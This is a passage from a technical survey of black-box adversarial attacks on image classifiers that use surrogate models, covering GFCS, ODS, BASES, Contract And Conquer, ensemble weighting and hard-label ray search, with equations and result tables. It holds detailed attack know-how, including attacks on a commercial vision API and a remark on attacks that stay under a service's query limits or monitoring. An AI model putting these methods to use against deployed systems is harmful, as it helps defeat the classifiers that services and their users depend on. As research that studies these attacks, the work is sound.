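*PriSM* (Ntais and Avgerinos, 2026) uses the target's answers to guide the search rather than to retrain the surrogate. One of its attacks modifies the random search over square patches from *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019). The modified attack uses the surrogate's gradients to make a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that most affect the classification. It is more likely to place squares in those parts, and makes them smaller there than elsewhere. If the map doesn't help against the target, the attack returns to random positions.

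The other attack uses CMA-ES, the evolution strategy in CG-Attack. Ntais and Avgerinos fill its first batch of candidates with adversarial examples made on the surrogate. These can come from standard attacks such as PGD or from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. The genetic algorithm runs entirely on the surrogate, so the attacker doesn't query the target until CMA-ES starts.

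Ntais and Avgerinos report that both attacks reduce queries by 30% to 60% across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, compared with attacks that use no surrogate. The saliency version needs fewer queries, while the evolutionary version succeeds more often. By comparison, choosing positions by the surrogate's gradient reduced SimBA+'s queries by only 17% on Inception-v3, and most of the surrogate's benefit in SimBA++ came from the transfer attack.

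### A conditional guarantee (Contract And Conquer)

In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) aim to prove that retraining the surrogate will eventually produce an adversarial example. They train a new surrogate for each image, so unlike Papernot and colleagues, they don't spread the training computation over many images.

The attacker first collects the target's answers for x and the 299 most similar images in a random sample of 10,000. They train a ResNet-18 on these answers, find an adversarial example z₁ for it within an ℓ∞ distance δ of x, and try z₁ on the target. If it fails, they add the target's answer to the training set, retrain the surrogate and search again in a smaller region. After round j, the next candidate must lie within a distance

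ρⱼ = t·‖zⱼ − zⱼ₋₁‖∞

of zⱼ, as well as within δ of x. The factor t is slightly below 1 and z₀ is x itself, so the distance between successive candidates shrinks at least as fast as powers of t.

The proof makes two assumptions about how the surrogate behaves. Its score for the target's answer on each training image must exceed every other class's score by more than 2m, and its scores must change by at most G times the ℓ∞ distance between two images. Once two successive candidates are closer than m/G, no score can change by as much as m, so the surrogate must give both the same label. It has learned the target's label for the earlier candidate, and it misclassifies the later one. The target must therefore have misclassified the earlier candidate already, and the attack would have stopped there. This must happen by round n − 1 if

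tⁿ⁻¹·δ ≤ m/G

The proof also assumes, crucially, that the attacker finds an adversarial example for the surrogate in every round. If the target classifies every image in the original region correctly, the same argument shows that the search on the surrogate must eventually fail. The attacker can check the assumption only by running the attack, so the theorem can't guarantee success in advance. Chistyakova and Pautov list weakening this assumption as future work.

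The ImageNet experiments had a limit of 500 queries, and the initial training set used about 300 of them. With t set to 0.99, the region's radius is guaranteed to shrink by only 1% per round, so reducing it to a tenth could take 229 rounds. The successful attacks may therefore have little to do with the shrinking region in the proof.

Contract And Conquer succeeded on all 100 images in each ImageNet test, using an average of about 490 queries. This is close to the limit because the attack keeps looking for a smaller perturbation after its first success. With only the top label available, the mean ℓ∞ size on a ResNet-50 was 0.153, compared with 0.180 for GeoDA, which had the next smallest mean. These perturbations are about three times the usual budget of 0.05. In three of the four ImageNet tests, the mean was above 0.125, the stated value of δ, so some successful examples must lie outside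 the region that the theorem covers.

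## Using surrogate gradients directly as steps (GFCS)

LeBA and Contract And Conquer use the target's outputs to improve the surrogate. Lord and colleagues argue that an ordinary pretrained surrogate is already good enough, and that earlier attacks used transfer too cautiously. P-RGF may take 50 measurements around an image before moving it, and LeBA runs its transfer attack only once every 20 iterations. If the surrogate and target have learned similar functions, most of this caution is unnecessary, and the attacker can take a long step along the surrogate's gradient and use a single query to check whether it helped.

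GFCS ("Gradient First, Coimage Second") uses the surrogate's gradient directly as a step, and uses other directions from the surrogate only when the gradient fails. The coimage is the set of directions that affect a network's scores.

### The algorithm

For untargeted attacks, GFCS maximises the margin loss. If fⱼ(x) is the target's score for class j, before the scores become probabilities, and y is the correct class, the loss is

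L_f(x) = max_{j≠y} fⱼ(x) − f_y(x)

This is the score difference from TREMBA's untargeted loss with its sign reversed, so it turns positive once the target model misclassifies the image. An attacker who sees only probabilities can still compute it, because log pⱼ − log p_y equals fⱼ − f_y for any two classes. Replacing f with a surrogate g gives the surrogate's margin loss L_g, whose gradient the attacker can compute without queries.

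The attacker has one or more surrogates and a fixed step length ε, and proceeds as follows.

1. Put all the surrogates on a list.
2. Draw a surrogate g at random from the list, cross it off, and compute its loss gradient at the current image, scaled to length 1:

 q = ∇L_g(x) / ‖∇L_g(x)‖

3. Query the target at Π(x + εq), where Π moves the image back within the budget. If the target's loss is higher than before, keep the new image and return to step 1. Otherwise try Π(x − εq) in the same way.
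4. If neither image raises the loss, return to step 2 with the next surrogate. Once the list is empty, draw a surrogate at random, take a random combination of its class-score gradients as q, and test it as in step 3. Repeat until a step succeeds, then return to step 1.

The attack ends when the target misclassifies the image or the queries run out. If a surrogate and the target take images of different sizes, the attacker resizes the image before passing it to the surrogate and backpropagates through the resizing, so the gradient matches the target's input size.

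The add-or-subtract test comes from SimBA, but SimBA takes its directions from a fixed set, whereas GFCS computes a new one from the current image. GFCS doesn't estimate the agreement α or the length of the target's gradient, as P-RGF does, or keep a running estimate, as the bandit attack and Subspace Attack do. Those attacks query points very close to the current image to measure slopes, then move the image separately. Every GFCS query tests a full step that the attacker may keep.

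A rough calculation shows why stepping along a surrogate gradient can be more efficient than stepping in a random direction. A step of length ε along a direction with cosine α to the target's gradient raises the loss by about εα‖∇L_f(x)‖, as long as the loss is nearly linear. For a random direction at ImageNet size, α is typically about 0.0019. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of only 0.1 would therefore raise the loss about 50 times as much with the same query.

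Lord and colleagues set the step length ε to 2.0 after a small search on separate images, and used it for all targets. This is long relative to the ℓ2 budget in their main tests, √(0.001·D), which is 12.3 for the 224-by-224 images of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and 16.4 for Inception-v3. About six to eight steps in a straight line would use up the budget. They found that tuning ε for each target would have helped, and that an attacker willing to fail on about 1% more images could use fewer queries.

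The step length also explains how both tests in step 3 can fail. If the loss were linear, either adding or subtracting q would raise it, unless q were perpendicular to the gradient. But over a distance of 2 the loss can curve enough that neither raises it, and near the edge of the budget the projection may cancel part of the step. The surrogate's gradient may therefore still be useful after both tests fail, since a shorter step along it might have worked.

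### Random combinations of class scores

The fallback in step 4 is output-diversified sampling (ODS), which Tashiro and colleagues introduced for both white-box and black-box attacks. The attacker draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class, collects the weights in a vector w, and computes

v = ∇(w·g(x)) / ‖∇(w·g(x))‖

This is the direction in which the sum of the surrogate's class scores, weighted by the random vector w, increases fastest. The surrogate's loss gradient is a special case, with a weight of 1 on the leading wrong class, −1 on the correct class and 0 on the rest. So GFCS tries the most obvious combination first and then samples others.

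ODS is meant to produce perturbations that change the output in different ways. Random noise produces many different images, but nearly all of them receive the same scores. Tashiro and colleagues measured this on a ResNet-50 target with a VGG-19 surrogate. They perturbed each of 100 ImageNet images ten times and measured the distances between the target's ten outputs, which averaged 0.79 with ODS and 0.07 with Gaussian noise of the same size. A surrogate with random weights gave no such diversity, so the effect depends on what the surrogate has learned.

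The difference comes from the small number of scores. The coimage is the span of the 1,000 class-score gradients, so it has at most 1,000 of the 268,203 dimensions of an Inception-v3 image. Changes orthogonal to it leave every score the same to first order, and they span at least 267,203 dimensions. On average, at most 0.4% of the squared length of a random pixel change lies in the coimage.

Every ODS direction is a weighted sum of the surrogate's class-score gradients, so the search has at most 1,000 dimensions per surrogate. If the surrogate's coimage were the same as the target's, a random direction in it would typically have a cosine of at least 0.032 with the target's gradient, 16 times the figure for the full space. The two spaces won't match exactly, but a random search in the surrogate's coimage is still better than one over all pixels whenever the target's gradient has a cosine above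 about 0.06 with its projection onto that space. ODS may do better than these figures suggest because its randomly weighted sums favour the directions that change the surrogate's scores most, and these are more likely to change the target's scores too.

Liu, Shi and colleagues trained an autoencoder to approximate the same kind of space. With ODS, the attacker computes the space for each image using only backpropagation through the surrogate.

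Lord and colleagues think the choice of fallback is decisive. A 2020 attack by Ma, Cheng and colleagues also tried surrogate gradients first, but it fell back on ordinary RGF over the whole image space. Lord and colleagues attribute its much weaker results to that fallback. They did not test this explanation directly by running GFCS with an RGF fallback.

ODS is also useful without the loss gradient. Tashiro and colleagues replaced the cosine waves in SimBA with ODS directions from four surrogates and attacked a ResNet-50 on 300 ImageNet images. The mean number of queries fell from 909 to 242 for untargeted attacks and from 7,114 to 3,503 for targeted ones, and the perturbations were about half as large. The results depended heavily on the surrogate. Untargeted attacks averaged 274 queries with only ResNet-34 and 660 with only VGG-19. Targeted attacks with only VGG-19 averaged 9,769 queries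 and succeeded on 88.0% of images, both worse than with the cosine waves. Adding surrogates did not always help. Untargeted attacks using ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 together averaged 223 queries, slightly fewer than with all four.

A search that stays inside the surrogate's coimage can get stuck where none of the available directions raises the loss. Tashiro and colleagues suspect this happened when they ran SimBA with the five surrogates trained on 100 other ImageNet classes. Untargeted attacks still took only 491 queries, about half as many as with cosine waves. But targeted attacks averaged 6,925, hardly fewer than without a surrogate, and their success rate dropped from 97.0% to 94.7%. The researchers suggest switching to random directions for a while when progress stalls. GFCS doesn't have this option, since its loss gradients and fallback directions both come from the surrogates.

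The first part of GFCS also wouldn't work with surrogates like these, because they have no score for the image's correct class. ODS doesn't require the surrogate to share any classes with the target.

### Results on ImageNet

Lord and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 2,000 correctly classified images per target, with a limit of 10,000 queries. They used either ResNet-152 alone as the surrogate or a set of four surrogates (VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2). To see what the fallback contributes, they also ran the attack with loss gradients only. The table gives the median number of queries for the complete attack with one surrogate, followed by success rates.

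| Target | Median queries, one surrogate | GFCS, one surrogate | Loss gradients only, one surrogate | GFCS, four surrogates | Loss gradients only, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 6 | 99.90% | 58.55% | 100% | 98.65% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 99.85% | 75.90% | 99.95% | 96.50% |
| Inception-v3 | 18 | 98.60% | 38.25% | 99.40% | 80.20% |

These query counts are very low. Each step uses at least one query, so on half of the ResNet-50 images the attack took at most four steps and produced a perturbation of length at most 8, about two thirds of the budget.

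LeBA came closest, with medians of 8 on VGG-16 and 27 on Inception-v3, but it first trained its surrogate on 1,000 other images, which GFCS does not need to do. SimBA++, which keeps the surrogate fixed, had medians of 30, 5 and 59 on the three targets, and P-RGF had 128, 62 and 282. P-RGF's default settings account for part of its gap.

Lord and colleagues report only medians, which favors GFCS because it struggles mainly on the few most difficult images. On Inception-v3 with one surrogate, it failed on 28 of the 2,000 images, compared with 11 for LeBA and one for ODS-RGF, which uses ODS directions to estimate a gradient. If each failure counted as 10,000 queries, the failures alone would add 140 queries to the mean for GFCS, 55 for LeBA and 5 for ODS-RGF. The median for ODS-RGF was 77 queries, over four times that of GFCS, but the ranking by mean could be different. Lord and colleagues expect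 ODS-RGF to be a more reliable fallback than the SimBA-style search they chose for simplicity.

GFCS kept its advantage at low query counts in two variations of the experiment. With a smaller ℓ2 budget of 5.0 on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, it was again the fastest on most images, although with one surrogate its success rate levelled off slightly below that of ODS-RGF. A step of 2 uses 40% of that budget, which leaves little room to correct a bad step. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-110 as the target and the much smaller ResNet-20 as the surrogate, every attack tested succeeded on all the images well within the query limit, and GFCS was still the fastest.

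### Where the queries go

With a single surrogate and no fallback, the attack gets stuck as soon as neither sign of a step works on the target, because the image stays the same and the surrogate returns the same gradient again. The complete attack switches to the fallback at this point. The version without a fallback fails on 41% of images for VGG-16, 24% for ResNet-50 and 62% for Inception-v3, so GFCS needs the fallback on roughly those percentages of images.

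This also helps to explain the median query counts. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, more than half of the images need only loss gradients, so removing the fallback leaves the median unchanged. On Inception-v3 fewer than half do, so the median attack includes some ODS queries. Using four surrogates raises the share of attacks that succeed without the fallback to 80% and cuts the median on Inception-v3 from 18 to 9.

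Some of the improvement with four surrogates probably comes from greater resemblance to the target, because the set includes a VGG and a ResNet. But it also includes a DenseNet and a MobileNet, and having more directions to try helps too. Without a fallback, the attack gets stuck only if all four gradients fail at the same image, and a successful step along any of them moves the image to a point where the others may work again.

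Lord and colleagues plotted how many loss-gradient queries and ODS fallback queries each image needed. On Inception-v3, many images need between one and ten queries, nearly all on loss gradients. Attacks that use both kinds would fail without the fallback, but it typically takes about ten times as many queries as the loss gradients. The fallback is slow because each ODS direction is a random guess in a space of up to 1,000 dimensions, and each success returns the attacker to the loss gradient, which may immediately fail again.

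Targeted attacks rely on the fallback more. Lord and colleagues tested targeted attacks on 1,000 images with the four surrogates, choosing a random target class t for each image. Instead of using the margin loss, they maximized log p_t, the logarithm of the target class's probability. More than half of the images used the fallback, compared with between about 1% and 20% in untargeted attacks with the same surrogates, though a large minority still needed only loss gradients.

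A likely reason is that transfer is easier when any wrong class will do. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, note that an untargeted example can succeed by pushing the target model's internal features in an unrelated direction. A targeted example has to move those features towards one particular class.

In the targeted test, GFCS needed far fewer queries than SimBA with ODS directions. This was the only comparison because Lord and colleagues had no targeted code for the other attacks. SimBA with ODS is GFCS's fallback method used alone, so the difference comes from trying the loss gradient first, although the two attacks may also have used different step lengths.

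### Whether the networks learn similar functions

Lord and colleagues take the low query counts to confirm their assumption that these networks learn similar functions. The results do show that a surrogate's gradient is far more useful than a random direction. They also show that this usefulness depends on the image, because the SimBA-PCA experiment, which used a fixed set of adversarial directions, needed many more queries.

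But the attack can succeed even when the similarity is quite weak. Liu, Chen and colleagues found nearly perpendicular gradients, but this is compatible with a cosine of 0.1, which is enough for the 50-fold gain calculated above. A few long steps with this much agreement may be enough, especially as the attacker discards every step that doesn't help. Lord and colleagues did not report the cosine similarities between their surrogates' and targets' gradients, which would have measured the agreement more directly.

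The differences between targets are also hard to interpret. The median number of queries with GFCS was 4 for ResNet-50, 6 for the third target and 18 for Inception-v3. Part of the difference must come from how easy each network is to fool, because the targets came in the same order in Cheng and colleagues' tests of RGF, which uses no surrogate. The rest may come from how closely each target resembles the ResNet-152 surrogate, since Inception-v3 took about twice as many queries as ResNet-50 with RGF and more than four times as many with GFCS.

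All the surrogates and targets were also convolutional networks, and each surrogate was trained on the same dataset as its target, with the same labels. Any similarity could come from the shared data as much as from a general tendency of neural networks. Lord and colleagues acknowledge that some networks may respond differently, and leave finding them to future work. The one hardened network they tried was not one of them.

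Networks look less consistently similar when compared in other ways. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) discusses an earlier study of ImageNet networks by Jones and colleagues. In that study, adversarially trained convolutional networks had highly similar internal representations, but ordinary ones, the kind that GFCS attacks in a handful of queries, did not. Klabunde and colleagues repeated the comparison with four measures of similarity, and robust ImageNet networks again had more similar representations. But the more robust the networks were, the less often they predicted the same class for an image. Similarity therefore depends on what is measured, and success with GFCS is evidence only about the directions that raise the loss near a given image.

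Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, studied those directions across a much wider range of networks. They took 69 ImageNet classifiers with similar accuracy, made adversarial examples on each using PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and tested them on all the others. Their score for a pair of networks is the natural logarithm of the percentage of images fooled, averaged over transfer both ways, so the maximum is about 4.6.

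| Networks compared | Average score | Images fooled, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, different random starts | 4.23 | 69% |
| ViT-S (a transformer), different random starts | 4.21 | 67% |
| ResNet-50, different training methods | 3.27 | 26% |
| ViT-S, different training methods | 3.44 | 31% |
| All pairs of the 69 architectures | 2.73 | 15% |

Retraining the same network from a new random start changes it much less than choosing another architecture. Even with the architecture fixed, changes such as different data augmentation or self-supervised training cut transfer by more than half. The scores measure transfer without any queries, and GFCS needs only a useful direction, not a finished adversarial example, so a score of 15% doesn't rule out an efficient attack. But the scores do suggest that pairs like ResNet-152 and ResNet-50 are among the easier ones. When Hwang and colleagues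 sorted the 69 networks into ten clusters by their scores, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 fell into the same cluster.

The basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, best predicted similarity. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) also found that adversarial examples from convolutional networks transferred worst to transformers, which Lord and colleagues did not test as targets. But the division isn't clean, as Hwang and colleagues found that the design of the first layer mattered about as much as basic components such as normalisation and attention. Their clusters put ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that begins by cutting the image into small patches, together with Swin and other transformers that do the same.

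## Searching over ensemble weights (BASES)

GFCS draws a surrogate at random for each step, even though some surrogates resemble the target more than others. BASES (Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search), by Cai and colleagues, instead combines many surrogates into a weighted ensemble and queries the target only to adjust the weights. With 20 surrogates, the search has at most 20 dimensions, compared with 268,203 for a search over the pixel values of an Inception-v3 input image.

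### An attack inside a search

The inner level of BASES is a white-box attack on the surrogates, which Cai and colleagues call the perturbation machine. Given weights w₁ to w_N that sum to 1, it looks for the perturbation within the budget that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ(x + δ)

where Lᵢ is a loss that falls as surrogate i moves towards the mistake the attacker wants. PGD finds an approximate solution without querying the target. The result depends on the weights, so each choice of weights gives a different perturbed image.

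The outer level searches for good weights:

1. Give every surrogate the same weight, run the inner attack and query the target with the result.
2. If the target still resists, pick one surrogate. Raise its weight by a fixed amount in one copy of the weights and lower it by the same amount in another, then rescale both copies to sum to 1.
3. Run the inner attack with each copy and query the target with both images.
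4. Keep the weights that brought the target closer to the desired mistake, and go on to the next surrogate.

Every query in BASES is a finished adversarial example that may succeed by itself.

### An example with three surrogates

Suppose that the losses are nearly linear, the budget is an ℓ2 distance, and the three surrogates' gradients are perpendicular and equally long. Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the directions of length 1 that reduce each surrogate's loss fastest. The inner attack then moves the image along w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃. If these directions have cosines of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.10 with the best direction for the target, the combined step has a cosine of

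(0.30w₁ + 0.02w₂ + 0.10w₃) / √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)

The attacker can't compute this number, but the target's loss falls in proportion to it, so the attacker can tell from the scores which of two candidates is better. Suppose the attack succeeds once the cosine reaches 0.305, and the attacker changes weights by 0.2 at a time.

| Query | Change | Weights after rescaling | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.242 |
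| 2 | Raise w₁ | 0.44, 0.28, 0.28 | 0.281 |
| 3 | Lower w₁ | 0.17, 0.42, 0.42 | 0.163 |
| 4 | Raise w₂ | 0.37, 0.40, 0.23 | 0.241 |
| 5 | Lower w₂ | 0.56, 0.10, 0.35 | 0.307 |

The attacker keeps the weights from query 2, then changes w₂ and succeeds on the fifth query. The attack would have failed with any one of the three surrogates alone.

### Results on ImageNet classifiers

Cai and colleagues used 20 pretrained ImageNet classifiers as surrogates and attacked VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Targeted attacks succeeded on more than 90% of images with as few as three queries on average, and untargeted attacks succeeded on more than 99% with one or two. They report that the earlier attacks they tested needed at least 30 times as many queries.

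With average query counts this low, the search adjusts few of the weights. Trying both changes to each of 20 weights takes 40 queries, so an attack that ends after three queries has adjusted only one weight. In untargeted attacks, the equally weighted ensemble must have fooled the target on the first query for many images. Much of the success is therefore due to ordinary transfer from a large ensemble.

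The set-up also favoured transfer. The surrogates included VGG-16, DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt-101, so every target was closely related to at least one of them, and the perturbation budget was larger than the 0.05 used in most of the ImageNet tests above. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) ran BASES with ten ordinary surrogates and a budget of 4/255. On 5,000 ImageNet images, it fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 81.1% of the time, compared with 89.6% for TREMBA, which used four surrogates, and 90.1% for LGV, a transfer attack that uses no queries. BASES failed on most images when the ResNet-50 was adversarially trained. These are only success rates, so BASES may still have used far fewer queries than TREMBA, but it evidently loses its lead in success rate when the budget is tighter.

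On Google Cloud Vision, untargeted BASES succeeded on 91% of images with an average of 2.9 queries. TREMBA was tested on the same service, but on too few images to show which attack is better.

Cai and colleagues also adapted the attack to classifiers that return only a top label. These classifiers give no scores for comparing sets of weights, so the attacker runs the search against a stand-in whose scores are available, saves the resulting images, and tries them one by one on the real target. This worked least well on ViT-L-16, a large transformer, where success rose from 18% to only 63%.

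### What more surrogates add

Cai and colleagues compared ensembles of 4, 10 and 20 surrogates and found that larger ensembles made targeted attacks more successful. A follow-up from the same group, *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023), separates the effect of adding surrogates from the effect of the search. It attacks object detectors, which find and label several objects in an image, and segmentation models, which label every pixel.

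Different detectors use different loss functions. In targeted attacks, the loss of the detector YOLOv3 was nearly 60 times that of another detector, Faster R-CNN, so in an equally weighted sum it drowned the other out. Cai, Tan and Asif therefore start from balanced weights

wᵢ = Σⱼ Lⱼ / (N·Lᵢ)

which make every wᵢLᵢ equal at the original image. They then search over the weights as in BASES. The table averages their targeted success rates over five target detectors, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255 and at most five queries.

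| Surrogates | Balanced start | Weight search | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN alone | – | – | 28.7% |
| Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | No | No | 9.8% |
| Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | No | Yes (as in BASES) | 24.2% |
| Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | Yes | No | 27.9% |
| Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | Yes | Yes | 48.7% |
| Three detectors | Yes | Yes | 57.4% |
| Four detectors | Yes | Yes | 66.3% |
| Five detectors | Yes | Yes | 67.7% |

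Adding YOLOv3 as a second surrogate with equal weights made the attack worse. Balancing the weights reversed this, but two surrogates were still no better than one until the attacker also searched over the weights. Some of the gain from the search must come from having five attempts instead of one. Trying five random sets of weights, chosen without looking at the scores, would have measured how much.

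The segmentation tests give stronger evidence for the search. The attacker used surrogates with ResNet-50 backbones (their main feature extractors) and tried to give every pixel in a region a chosen wrong class. On a PSPNet target with a ResNet-101 backbone, five surrogates without the search changed 23.9% of the region's pixels to that class, and 20 queries raised the share to 69.1%. Two surrogates with 20 queries reached 51.8%, far more than five surrogates with none, so queries can make up for a shortage of surrogates, at least when the target differs moderately from them. On a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, the search with five surrogates raised the share from 52.2% to 92.9%. In untargeted tests, most of the improvement came in the first three or four steps.

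For image classifiers, the largest ensembles come from a study without any queries. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, made targeted adversarial examples on up to 64 classifiers and tested them on others, such as Swin and ConvNeXt. With T surrogates, the success rate roughly followed

success = a·log T + C

where a and C depend on the target and the chosen class. Each doubling of the ensemble therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps about as much as going from two to four but takes 16 times as many additional models.

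Large ensembles also need a suitable optimiser. Liu and colleagues found that when they simply averaged the surrogates' gradients, the gradients cancelled more as they added surrogates, until the attack stalled. They recommend optimisers that reduce the variation among gradients or favour directions the surrogates share. This cancellation is also a reason to search over weights, because the attacker can reduce the influence of surrogates whose gradients point away from directions that work on the target.

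### The price of each query

Each query in BASES takes a lot of computation to prepare. If the inner attack takes ten PGD steps on 20 surrogates, every query requires 200 gradient computations, compared with at most one in GFCS. The attacker must also find 20 suitable classifiers and have the memory to run them.

If an earlier attack needs 90 queries and BASES needs three, BASES saves about 21 cents per image at Clarifai's old rate. An attacker who pays only for queries might not find this saving worthwhile. BASES makes more sense if the service limits the number of queries or monitors for long runs of similar images.

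### When no weighting works

The inner attack can produce only the perturbations that some weighting of the surrogates leads to. In the example above, the best weights are proportional to the three cosines and give a combined cosine of

√(0.30² + 0.02² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.317

If the attack succeeded only at 0.35, no choice of weights would work and further queries would be wasted. The weights must also be positive, so the attacker can at best remove a surrogate that points the wrong way, whereas Subspace Attack can reverse that direction and use it.

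The search is fast but limited because it has few dimensions. Querying the target along new directions, as P-RGF does, could overcome this limit, but BASES doesn't do this. An attacker could instead add surrogates of a different kind or start a pixel-based attack from the best image found so far.

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* splits the error of a transferred example into two parts and concludes that the best ensembles contain surrogates that are easy to attack and disagree with one another. But it finds a trade-off between these properties, so the attacker generally can't maximise both.

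### Choosing weights without the target

Several later attacks adjust the weights without querying the target for each image. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, test the surrogates on one another. Their attack, AdaEA, takes a trial step along each surrogate's gradient and measures the loss this causes on the others. Let sₖᵢ be the loss of surrogate k after a step along surrogate i's gradient. With K surrogates, surrogate i gets the score

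ρᵢ = β/(K−1) · Σₖ≠ᵢ sₖᵢ/sₖₖ

The ratio compares the step with the one surrogate k's own gradient would have given. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and β controls how unequal the weights become. AdaEA also discards the parts of the combined gradient where the surrogates disagree strongly.

AdaEA favours gradients that work on many models, but the target may not be typical. If the ensemble contains one transformer and several convolutional networks, AdaEA may give the transformer a low weight even when the target is a transformer. BASES can correct this after a few queries.

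Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, argue that suppressing disagreement discards useful variety. Their attack, SMER, takes small steps on one surrogate at a time, in random order, and updates the weights to increase the ensemble's loss on the current image. They describe the weight update as reinforcement learning, but it is gradient descent on the weights. It moves weight towards surrogates that the image already fools, which may not be the ones most like the target.

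Tang and colleagues compared the methods on three transformers designed or trained to resist attacks, using four convolutional surrogates. The table gives average untargeted success rates with two basic attacks.

| Weights | Iterative gradient steps | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 28.6% | 52.9% |
| AdaEA | 37.2% | 52.0% |
| SMER | 41.1% | 64.6% |

AdaEA's advantage over equal weights disappeared when the attack used momentum. SMER did best both with and without momentum, but it also changes how the attack takes its steps, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. A wider benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), also found that methods with adaptive weights or explicit constraints on the gradients beat plain ensembles.

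An attacker can also use queries to choose surrogates once per target model instead of once per image. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) fingerprints the target with queries and picks the surrogate, or set of surrogates, that best matches it. The choice stopped improving after about 200 images. If each of those images takes one query, an attacker with 1,000 images to alter would average 0.2 fingerprinting queries per image.

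*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation an ensemble needs by selecting a few surrogates from a large pool at each step, so the pool can grow without slowing the steps. BASES runs a complete attack on the ensemble for every query, so the same change could remove much of its computation. The attacker would then need to make sure that a change in the target's score came from the weights and not from a different draw of surrogates.

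## Transfer priors when only the top label is returned

BASES, like almost every attack above, compares the target's scores for two images to see which is closer to a mistake. But some services return only the top label. If a small change lowers the probability of "school bus" from 0.93 to 0.91, the label stays the same, so the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. The label changes only at the decision boundary, the surface that separates one class from another, so there is no slope to measure anywhere else.

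Hard-label attacks, which read only the top label, work at the target's decision boundary. They usually start from an image that the target already gets wrong, such as a photograph of another class, and move it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. The attacker has an adversarial image from the beginning, so researchers compare these attacks by how small the perturbation is after a given number of queries.

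### Biasing a walk along the boundary

The Boundary Attack of 2018 takes random sideways steps along the boundary and small steps towards the original image, and typically needs hundreds of thousands of queries. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, changed how it chooses the sideways steps. They replaced independent pixel noise with Perlin noise, a smooth pattern from computer graphics. They also applied a mask that concentrates each step on the pixels where the adversarial image still differs most from the original. Finally, they mixed each random direction η with a surrogate's gradient p, after removing the part of p that points towards or away from the original:

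η_biased = (1 − w)·η + w·p

Brunner and colleagues argue that even a surrogate too weak for a transfer attack can help here. The random part still covers every direction, so a poor surrogate slows the search but doesn't make it fail. However, the attacker sets w by hand, and if w is large and the surrogate is misleading, the search can be slower than with no surrogate.

The experiments were targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 1,000 ImageNet images, an ℓ2 limit of 25.9 and 15,000 queries. A PGD transfer attack from the surrogate, Inception-ResNet-v2, succeeded on only 9% of images. The table gives the success rates of the boundary search.

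| Other changes | No surrogate | With surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 38% |
| Mask | 44% | 49% |
| Smooth noise | 57% | 60% |
| Both | 80% | 85% |

The surrogate added three to five points in every row, which supports the argument, but smooth noise and the mask each helped more. The gain was also inconsistent. After 10,000 queries, the attack had succeeded on 69% of images with all three changes and 72% without the surrogate. Stronger surrogates did better in a 2018 competition with a limit of 1,000 queries, reducing the median ℓ2 perturbation from 15.1 to 9.5.

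### Measuring distance along a ray

Another approach is to look for the direction in which the boundary lies closest. Let θ be a direction from the original image x, and let r(θ) be the distance to the first misclassified image along it:

r(θ) = min{ λ > 0 : the target misclassifies x + λθ/‖θ‖ }

The attacker wants the direction θ that minimises r, the distance along the ray to the decision boundary. Unlike the label, r usually changes smoothly as the ray turns, so the attacker can follow its gradient. To measure r, the attacker takes a correctly classified and a misclassified point on the ray, then repeatedly queries the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the boundary. Seventeen queries narrow an interval of length 10 to less than 0.0001.

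An ordinary finite difference would need a binary search for every direction, or about 3,400 queries for 200 directions. Sign-OPT, an attack from 2020, uses one query per direction instead. The attacker turns the ray slightly towards a random direction u and queries the point at the old distance r(θ). If the target classifies it correctly, the boundary is now farther away. If not, it is closer. Adding up the signs gives the estimate

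v = Σᵢ sign(r(θ + σuᵢ) − r(θ))·uᵢ

In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues calculate how accurate this estimate is. For q perpendicular random directions in D dimensions, its squared cosine with the gradient of r is on average

[1 + (2/π)(q − 1)] / D

Exact slopes along the same q directions would give a cosine of √(q/D), where D is the input dimension. Using only their signs reduces the cosine by about 20%, which is a small loss given that it takes a seventeenth of the queries. The high input dimension is still the larger problem, since 200 directions give a cosine of only 0.022 at ImageNet size.

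### Adding surrogate gradients

To improve the estimate, Ma, Xu and colleagues add the gradient of the surrogate's own boundary distance. The attacker can't differentiate through a binary search, so they first find the surrogate's boundary along θ, at a distance λ₀, without querying the target. They then hold λ₀ fixed and differentiate

h(θ) = s_y − max_{j≠y} sⱼ

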